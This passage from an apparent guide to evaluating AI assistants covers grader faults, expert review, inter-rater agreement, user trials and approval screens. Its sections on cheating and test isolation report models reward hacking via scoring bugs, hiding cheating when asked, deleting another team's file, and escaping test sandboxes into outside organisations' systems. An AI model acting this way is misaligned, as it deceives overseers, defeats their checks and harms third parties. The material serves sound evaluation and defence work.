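A simulated user words its messages differently in every trial, so it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the wording or from the AI's own inconsistency. Yao and colleagues wanted the wording to vary because real customers vary too, so their pass^k covers both kinds of variation. A shop that wants to know which kind causes a failure can script the customer's messages in advance and run the trial again.

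### When the score is wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The first score badly understated what the model could do, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise came from the fixes and how much from the new setup.

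Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions asked the agent to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" the flight-booking task by finding the customer a better deal.

Other faults make scores too high. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found faulty grading in seven and faulty tasks in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

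Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all of τ-bench's airline tasks with results on the 26 that earlier researchers had found to be sound. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Bad answer keys had made the agents look less capable than they were, but those keys probably don't explain why the same agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next.

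Anthropic's main safeguard is to have people read transcripts before it trusts a score. Testers naturally start with the failures, because those need fixing. They should also read some passes, since nobody complains about a trial that passed by mistake.

### Cheating

Sometimes the agent under test produces the false pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. When METR asked the models about this behavior, their answers correctly identified it as not what users wanted.

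Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

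Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be partly luck. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck.

Cheating can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly. Warnings against cheating helped, and the strictest cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at times. Many did not admit it afterwards, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check.

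A refund assistant has fewer tools than these agents and less room to cheat, so it may cheat at a different rate. But if the grader passes any trial in which the customer's support ticket is marked "resolved", and the assistant can edit tickets, the assistant could pass by closing the ticket without paying the refund. The grader should instead check the payment records, which the assistant can't edit directly.

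*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems. The agents have no access to the data that decides their score, and a separate program calculates the score with standard code. Another model, which the researchers checked against human judgement, then reads every transcript for signs of cheating.

### Isolating the tests

Testers have to keep trials independent of one another. If the program skips the reset after a successful kettle trial, the next one starts with a refund already in the database. The assistant would be right to refuse a second refund, but the grader might count this as a failure, or find the old refund and count it as a pass. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the saved history of earlier trials. If several trials fail because the computer they share ran out of memory, they are really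 a single failure.

Shared records can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. If a product's trials share a memory or a folder, one bad run can influence many later ones.

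Tests must also be kept separate from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. It first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

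Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says it might have helped if the testers had checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran, and told the models which systems were off limits.

The refund assistant's tests involve no hacking, but a careless setup could still issue real refunds or email real customers. The shop needs a fake payment service, invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. Before the first trial, a tester should try to send a payment and an email from inside the test environment and confirm that both are blocked.

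## Expert review of outputs

Testers use code and model graders to detect failures they already know about. To find other failures, someone has to read transcripts of what the product did. In the first form of human-in-the-loop testing, people who know the subject judge these transcripts without using the product. For the refund assistant, a good reviewer would be an employee who has handled returns for years.

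### From transcripts to failure types

Practitioners call this kind of review error analysis. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a procedure they adapted from qualitative research.

Expert review starts with a sample of transcripts. A random sample shows how common each problem is, but a small one can miss rare problems. Reviewers can find more failures per hour by selecting complaints, very long conversations or trials that a grader has flagged. However, complaints leave out problems that customers don't report, and graders tend to flag problems they can already recognise. *AI Evals* therefore recommends including some random transcripts in every batch.

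The reviewer reads each transcript and writes a short note about the first thing that went wrong. If the refund assistant looks up the wrong order, says the order is too old to return, and then argues with an angry customer, the note should say "looked up the wrong order", because the refusal and the argument both followed from that mistake. Reviewers who note only the first mistake may miss an unrelated one later in the conversation, so those with enough time can note every independent failure.

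The reviewer's notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't at fault. *AI Evals* gives the example of an assistant that says an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The assistant may have no way to get the link, but the customer still needs it.

Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to read at least 30 transcripts before asking a model for suggestions, since its guesses could influence what they notice. The model can then search a pool of about 100 transcripts for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure types while a person is still making notes. The review can stop when new transcripts no longer change the list.

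The reviewer then groups the notes into failure types and counts them. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment rentals, did this in a spreadsheet. Three types accounted for more than 60% of the problems: awkward conversations, failures to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant had correctly handled only 33% of requests with dates such as "two weeks from now", and this rose to 95% after the team wrote tests for them and worked on the failures. This is one of a consultant's success stories, with no comparison group, but it shows how a vague sense that an assistant is unreliable can become a specific fault that developers can fix.

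Airbnb's engineers recommend much the same procedure. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, gives a fictionalised example in which a team reads 100 answers about a travel site's support policies. The team finds 15 with invented policy details, eight that are correct but too long, five refusals of valid questions and three with broken formatting. A generic "helpfulness" score could have hidden all of these problems.

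### Ranking failures by severity

A rare failure can be worse than a common one. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues at Adobe, 2025) ranks errors by whether users can notice them and recover. A severity 0 error, the worst kind, is a wrong answer that looks right. In a severity 1 error, the answer looks wrong and the user can't get a better one. In a severity 2 error, the answer looks wrong but the user can recover, usually by rewording the question.

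Suppose a reviewer finds a failure in 30 of the refund assistant's transcripts, out of a random sample of 100:

| Failure type | Transcripts | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for details the customer has already given | 12 | 2 |
| Ignores a request to speak to an employee | 8 | 1 |
| Tells a customer that a valid claim is too late | 6 | 0 |
| Refunds the wrong order without naming the item | 4 | 0 |

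The repeated questions are the most common failure, but the shop should probably start with the last two rows, because those customers may never realise anything went wrong. However, Adobe's scale covers only effects on the user. If the assistant pays a $180 refund without approval, the customer has nothing to complain about, so the shop also needs to consider the cost to itself.

Whether an output "looks wrong" is also subjective, since an expert may spot an error that a beginner would miss. Maharaj and colleagues therefore ask reviewers a series of simpler questions and work out the error's severity from the answers. When reviewers disagree, an expert decides.

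The shop can now turn its findings into graders. Code can check the wrong orders and the valid claims, because the database holds the order numbers and dates. Detecting when a request for an employee was ignored probably takes a model. The repeated questions may not need a grader yet, because *AI Evals* advises first fixing anything that a clearer instruction to the product would solve.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

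If two reviewers often disagree about what counts as a failure, a grader based on their verdicts will be unreliable too. Suppose two employees separately grade the same 100 transcripts:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **First reviewer fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of the transcripts, so they would often agree by chance. Two people handing out verdicts at random at these rates would both pass 81% of the transcripts (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), giving 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

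kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The figure is so low because, as the table shows, the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them failed.

Gaps like this occur in real studies. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labelled chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. The experts agreed 77.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0.58. Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from chatbots on three qualities, and their kappas were 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse".

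### One expert or several

*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert, a "benevolent dictator", decide what counts as good. This gives the team a single standard and avoids long arguments. The guide suggests that if a company needs five experts to judge one conversation, its product may be too broad in scope. Airbnb's engineers also want one person to have the final say after the team has discussed what counts as correct.

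The main argument for using several reviewers is that nobody can measure a lone expert's blind spots. Reviewers with different jobs also notice different problems. According to *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), engineers catch technical faults such as tool errors, while product managers notice confusing replies and missing features. A company that operates in several countries may need reviewers from each, because a reply that seems polite in one country may seem cold in another.

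Disagreement can also reveal an unclear rule, such as one that doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. In such cases, Girme and colleagues advise, "if your experts disagree on a label, stop". The reviewers should find the rule that divided them, rewrite it and regrade the affected transcripts. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the written instructions for common gaps before the experts start, because their time is expensive.

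Adding reviewers helps only if they know the subject. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' ratings of summaries with those of crowd workers and two model graders. On three of the four criteria, the crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than the models did. On the fourth, fluency, neither the crowd workers nor the models agreed with the experts.

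A small shop could reasonably let one experienced employee decide the grades and ask a second to grade some of the same transcripts. It can use models to help choose which transcripts the second person grades. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several models had labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models had labelled differently.

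### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers often change their minds about what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build graders for a model that picked out names from tweets. As the participants read the model's outputs, they found new kinds of failure, wanted to add criteria, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades.

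People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, a problem the researchers call criteria drift. Husain saw the same thing at Honeycomb, a software company, where the expert judging an AI that writes database queries realised he had been inconsistent about borderline cases.

Drift isn't always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the question of whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to the examples they saw. A reviewer who has read 40 refund messages without a payment date may stop marking the omission as a failure, even though customers still want the date. One safeguard is to write down the reason for each change to the criteria and ask a colleague who hasn't read the transcripts whether it makes sense.

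Later tools are designed to accommodate drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring rules from examples instead of stating the rules first. A team without such a tool can read a first batch of outputs without a detailed checklist, write the criteria, and then regrade that batch. The criteria should stay fixed while reviewers label the examples that will test a model grader. If they change, the grader may seem to fail because the standard has changed.

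### Checking a model grader

To test a model grader, a team compares its verdicts with human labels. *AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type, in three groups:

- **Training examples** (10–20%) can go into the grader's instructions to show it what to look for.
- **Development examples** (40–45%) show where the grader disagrees with people, so that the team can improve the instructions.
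- **Test examples** (40–45%) stay unused until the grader is finished. The team has then had no chance to tune the grader to them.

Disagreements are often easy to fix. In the Airbnb example, a grader that checks whether answers match the source documents agrees with the human expert 78% of the time. The grader is failing accurate paraphrases. After the team rewrites its instructions and adds examples, agreement rises to 88%. Husain reports that Honeycomb's grader took three rounds to exceed 90% agreement. He asks experts for a pass or fail with a written reason, and says giving the grader these reasons as examples often raises agreement by 15–20%.

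Experts should label the transcripts before they see the grader's verdicts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI grader's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught only 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Overall agreement can also hide a useless grader. If 90% of the refund assistant's conversations are good, a grader that passes everything will be right 90% of the time without catching a single failure. Testers therefore need two separate rates:

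- The **true positive rate (TPR)** is the share of good transcripts that the grader passes.
- The **true negative rate (TNR)** is the share of bad transcripts that the grader fails.

Here "positive" means a good transcript. *AI Evals* uses it to mean a transcript with an error, which swaps the two rates, so testers should check which meaning a source uses.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the grader passes 80% of the refund assistant's transcripts. Its TPR is 0.95 and its TNR is 0.60, so it passes nearly all the good transcripts but also 40% of the bad ones. The observed pass rate therefore mixes correct and mistaken passes:

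observed = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

corrected pass rate = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the refund assistant, this is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 727 would be good and 273 bad. The grader would pass 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, 800 in total. Using the *AI Evals* rates in this formula without swapping them would give an impossible 136%.

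Correcting for a model grader's errors can also raise a score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader's verdicts on legal answers with those of human raters. The raters accepted 72% of the answers and the grader only 62%, because it often rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough. The grader accepted 85% of the answers that the raters accepted (its true positive rate) and rejected 97% of those they rejected (its true negative rate).

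*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate error bars for the corrected rate. Those error bars must cover uncertainty about both the grader and the product. If the shop estimated the two rates from 40 good and 40 bad transcripts, and the grader then scored 1,000 others, the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 89%, so the shop couldn't yet rule out the original 80%. Grading more transcripts automatically would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

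The shop might do better without the grader. If an employee judged 80 random transcripts and passed 58 of them, the interval would be about 62% to 81%. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and found that with every grader, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier test, even a small model was accurate enough to make using a grader with the correction worthwhile.

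The formula works even if the new transcripts contain more failures than the labelled ones, as long as the grader's two rates stay the same. The rates may change if an update to the refund assistant removes its obvious mistakes and leaves only subtle ones. The grader will then probably miss a larger share of the mistakes, and the shop will need new labels. The correction also becomes unstable as the sum of the two rates approaches 1. For example, a grader that passes everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the formula divides by zero.

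### How well model graders agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. Graders generally did better on narrow tasks with clear criteria than on open-ended ones such as counselling.

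Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human standard. In one of those studies, a grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

When experts disagree, a model grader may do about as well as one of them. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation between their scores was 0.57, and the correlation between their scores and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.59. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model grader comparing only ten pairs of research reports matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. These results support using model graders for such work, but also show that expert judgment is a weak standard for evaluating them.

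Adding more model graders helps less than it might seem, because graders can make the same errors and even a unanimous panel can be wrong. Li and colleagues found that groups of graders had some of the highest agreement rates. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one grader made on a health test and found that three other models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

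A model grader can also detect a failure that never gets reported. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic release check found no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The model grader had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The release check also didn't use those scores.

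### What review finds and misses

Expert review is good at finding subtle errors, including those that depend on several messages. In one of the coffee conversations, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". A reviewer who has read the whole conversation can tell which order she means and whether the agent has lost track of it. Review also reveals expectations that nobody wrote down. For example, the refund assistant might follow the shop's policy when it passes a large claim to an employee, but fail to make clear to the customer what happens next.

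Rare failures are harder to find by reviewing a sample of outputs. If one conversation in 200 goes wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no failures. Reviewers also learn little about consistency, because a transcript records only one run.

A transcript also doesn't show what the customer did afterwards. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund and she replies "OK, thanks", she may have accepted the decision, phoned the shop or asked her bank to reverse the charge. Maharaj and colleagues face the same problem at Adobe, where an error's severity depends partly on whether the user can recover from it.

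## Trials with people using the product

In a user trial, the second form of human-in-the-loop testing, people use the product and testers measure what they achieve with it. A trial consists of many people's sessions rather than a single run of one scenario. It can show what customers do after the assistant makes a mistake.

### Running a user trial

The shop would first recruit people who resemble its customers. Choong and colleagues describe user-based testing as giving realistic tasks to representative users at different stages of a product's life. The shop's own staff would be poor participants because they know the return policy. A group made up entirely of daily chatbot users would also be a poor choice.

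Each participant gets a goal, such as "You bought a kettle 12 days ago and don't want it. Get your money back." The testers don't suggest what to type, because choosing the words is part of the task. If they handed out a message that included the order number, they wouldn't find out that many customers leave it out.

During each session, the testers record whether the right refund reached the test database, how long it took, and whether the participant knows what happened. They also record corrections, such as "no, the kettle, not the toaster", and how often the participant accepts what the assistant tells them, which is called reliance. They have to measure reliance separately for right and wrong answers, since accepting a wrong answer is a failure.

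Finally, the trial needs a control group. The testers might randomly assign half the participants to the shop's existing returns form. If 85% of people get their refund through the assistant but 95% get it through the form, the assistant has done worse than the form. Random assignment matters because people who chose the assistant themselves would probably be better at using it.

### Testing before the AI exists

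The shop can do much of this before it builds the assistant. In a Wizard of Oz test, participants type into what looks like a chatbot, but a hidden employee writes the replies. The employee follows the return policy and enters refunds in a test database.

Having an employee pose as the AI shows what customers ask for, which details they omit and whether they accept a refusal from what they think is a machine. It can't show how often the real model will fail. The employee is also likely to understand vague messages better than the finished product will, and to reply more slowly. Set phrases and a few planned mistakes make the imitation more realistic.

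Testers can also replace the hidden person with a fixed script. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that attempted the same 18 actions for everyone, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the assistant behaving differently.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

A product that does well when tested alone may still fail to help its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an Oxford-led study of 1,298 UK adults.

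Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that people might face at home, such as a sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, was the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. Participants completed up to two scenarios. For each, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming one relevant condition was enough for the conditions to count as correct. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

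The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions. The table shows these results, the group sizes that Bean and colleagues report, and how often a relevant condition came up when people talked to the models:

| Group | People | Model alone: relevant condition | Model alone: right action | Relevant condition came up in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
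| GPT-4o | 340 | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 314 | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |
| Control | 301 | – | – | – |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

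The exchange broke down in two places. First, people often didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

Second, people often didn't use the right answer when a chatbot gave it to them. Their final responses included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

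The chatbots made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would have missed most of this. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The behavior of simulated users was also a poor predictor of what real people did.

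*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the poor results to a "preformulation gap," meaning that patients can't ask a well-formed question because they don't know which facts matter. Doctors close the gap by taking a history, much as a refund assistant asks which item the customer means. The paper cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 of 80 patients.

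### Newer trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are obsolete. Current chatbots may ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly, but only another trial with the public can show whether people now do better with them. Newer models don't necessarily give better advice, even when tested without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* and found no overall improvement in the newer ones, although these too have since been replaced.

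Trials with medically trained users have been more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a chatbot found the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Knowing some medicine probably helped the students describe the cases and judge the answers.

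People can do better with an AI than without it and still do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI assistance improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If the same were true of a shop's refund decisions, having an employee work with the AI would slow decisions down without making them more accurate.

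Some trials suggest that people improve AI output by checking or revising it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI. They usually caught these, and they made fewer errors overall in their assessments with AMIE's help. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care. Raters scored AI drafts revised by doctors higher than texts written by doctors alone or by the AI alone, though a higher rating doesn't prove that families would understand the text better.

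A trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes when clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, worked with or without an AI tool that checked their notes. Michigan Public (2026) identifies the tool's model as GPT-4o. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, the tool improved the quality of the officers' decisions. But *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, among 9,691 patients enrolled. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

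A tool also can't help if people don't use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that clinicians had to click a button to get feedback from an earlier version of the Kenyan tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Testers who require every participant to use a product won't discover this problem.

### Planting errors on purpose

Users can't report errors they don't notice. Google PAIR's design guide *Errors + Graceful Failure* uses the term "background errors" for those that neither the user nor the system registers. Testers can measure how often users miss errors by planting some, called seeded errors, and counting how many people notice and repair them.

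For example, the refund assistant might refund the toaster instead of the kettle and then say "I've refunded your $45". The testers count how many participants object, and how many of those end the session with only the correct refund.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

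Without seeded errors, testers have to wait for the product to make its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Ideally, physicians would always switch to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and always keep their own when only they were right. They did so 64.3% and 64.6% of the time, respectively.

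Physicians resisted a wrong answer from the AI 92% of the time when they saw no support for it in the AI's sources, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought a source supported it. These figures come from just 25 and 23 decisions, out of 736 in the whole study, because the AI was seldom wrong when the physician was right. Planting errors in the AI's answers would have produced more of these cases. The harder questions may also have had more convincing sources, so the citations may not explain the whole drop.

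The measured rate of over-reliance, which means accepting the product's output when it is wrong, depends on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so this figure can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

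Users don't always rely too heavily on the product. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with those of doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the report.

### How many errors remain

Testers can combine a product's error rate with what its users do about the errors. Let e be the share of tasks in which the product makes an error, d the share of those errors that users detect, and r the share of detected errors that they repair. Then:

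errors left standing = e(1 − d·r)

Suppose the shop has two versions of its assistant. One makes more mistakes but names the item and the amount before it pays. The other is more accurate but only says "All done!" For 1,000 customers, the results might be:

| | Names the item | Says "All done!" |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 6% |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Repair rate (r) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
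| Errors made | 100 | 60 |
| Errors detected | 60 | 12 |
| Errors repaired | 48 | about 10 |
| Errors left standing | 52 (5.2%) | about 50 (5.0%) |

The second version makes 40% fewer errors, but almost as many go undetected. If it also named the item, and users then detected 60% of its errors, only 3.1% of customers would end up with an error. Testing the assistant alone would not reveal this easy improvement.

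The repair rate depends on what the product lets people do. Google PAIR advises that a person who takes over when an AI fails needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. A customer who notices the toaster refund but can't find a way to cancel it has detected the error without repairing it.

The formula leaves out errors that the product corrects itself. It also leaves out correct results that users spoil, for example by cancelling the right refund. If users spoil a share f of the correct results, the total rises by (1 − e)f. With f at 2%, another 1.9% of customers would end up with a wrong result in the more accurate version.

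### Testing the approval step

The employee who approves refunds over $100 is also a user, and the shop relies on her to catch the assistant's mistakes. To test whether she does, testers can mix bad claims into a queue of good ones. One bad claim might be for a $180 coffee machine bought 45 days ago, and another for an order the shop has already refunded. The testers then count both the bad claims she rejects and the good ones she approves, because she could catch every bad claim by rejecting everything.

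Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that human approval can be a weak safeguard. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use its coding tool, which asks users for permission to run commands, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

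Anthropic was announcing that automated check as its new default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer would. Even so, the detection rate was only 13.6%, so real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss many.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. In normal use, people approve 97% of the coding tool's permission prompts, though most of those commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they look carefully when a decision is less routine and they can see what it involves.

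Approval prompts can fail because they give users too little information, as well as because they appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

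*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps people reject unsafe requests from an AI agent. Eighty people reviewed a mixture of safe and unsafe requests on one of four screens. With only a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, they approved 32.5%. With a screen that linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, but the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

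People who saw the linked evidence also approved fewer of the safe requests (85.8%, compared with 91.7% for those who saw the short description). This small difference may also be due to chance, but it could matter in a shop where nearly all claims are valid. If 50 of 1,000 large claims were bad, then at these rates showing the linked evidence would stop about 15 more bad refunds but also reject about 56 more good ones. The median decision would take 33 seconds instead of 16. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so an employee who rarely sees a bad claim might behave differently.

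For the shop, a useful approval screen would show the item, the purchase date, any earlier refunds and the rule that applies, not just "Approve $180?" The screen should take these details from the database, because a summary written by the assistant could repeat the assistant's mistake.

Asking people whether they feel in control cannot replace measuring what they approve. Of the 18 actions in Yan's study, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on every action separately approved 40.3% of these. Some may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked even fewer of the unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then usually said yes when asked. Yet their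 ratings of their control did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

### Cost and sample size

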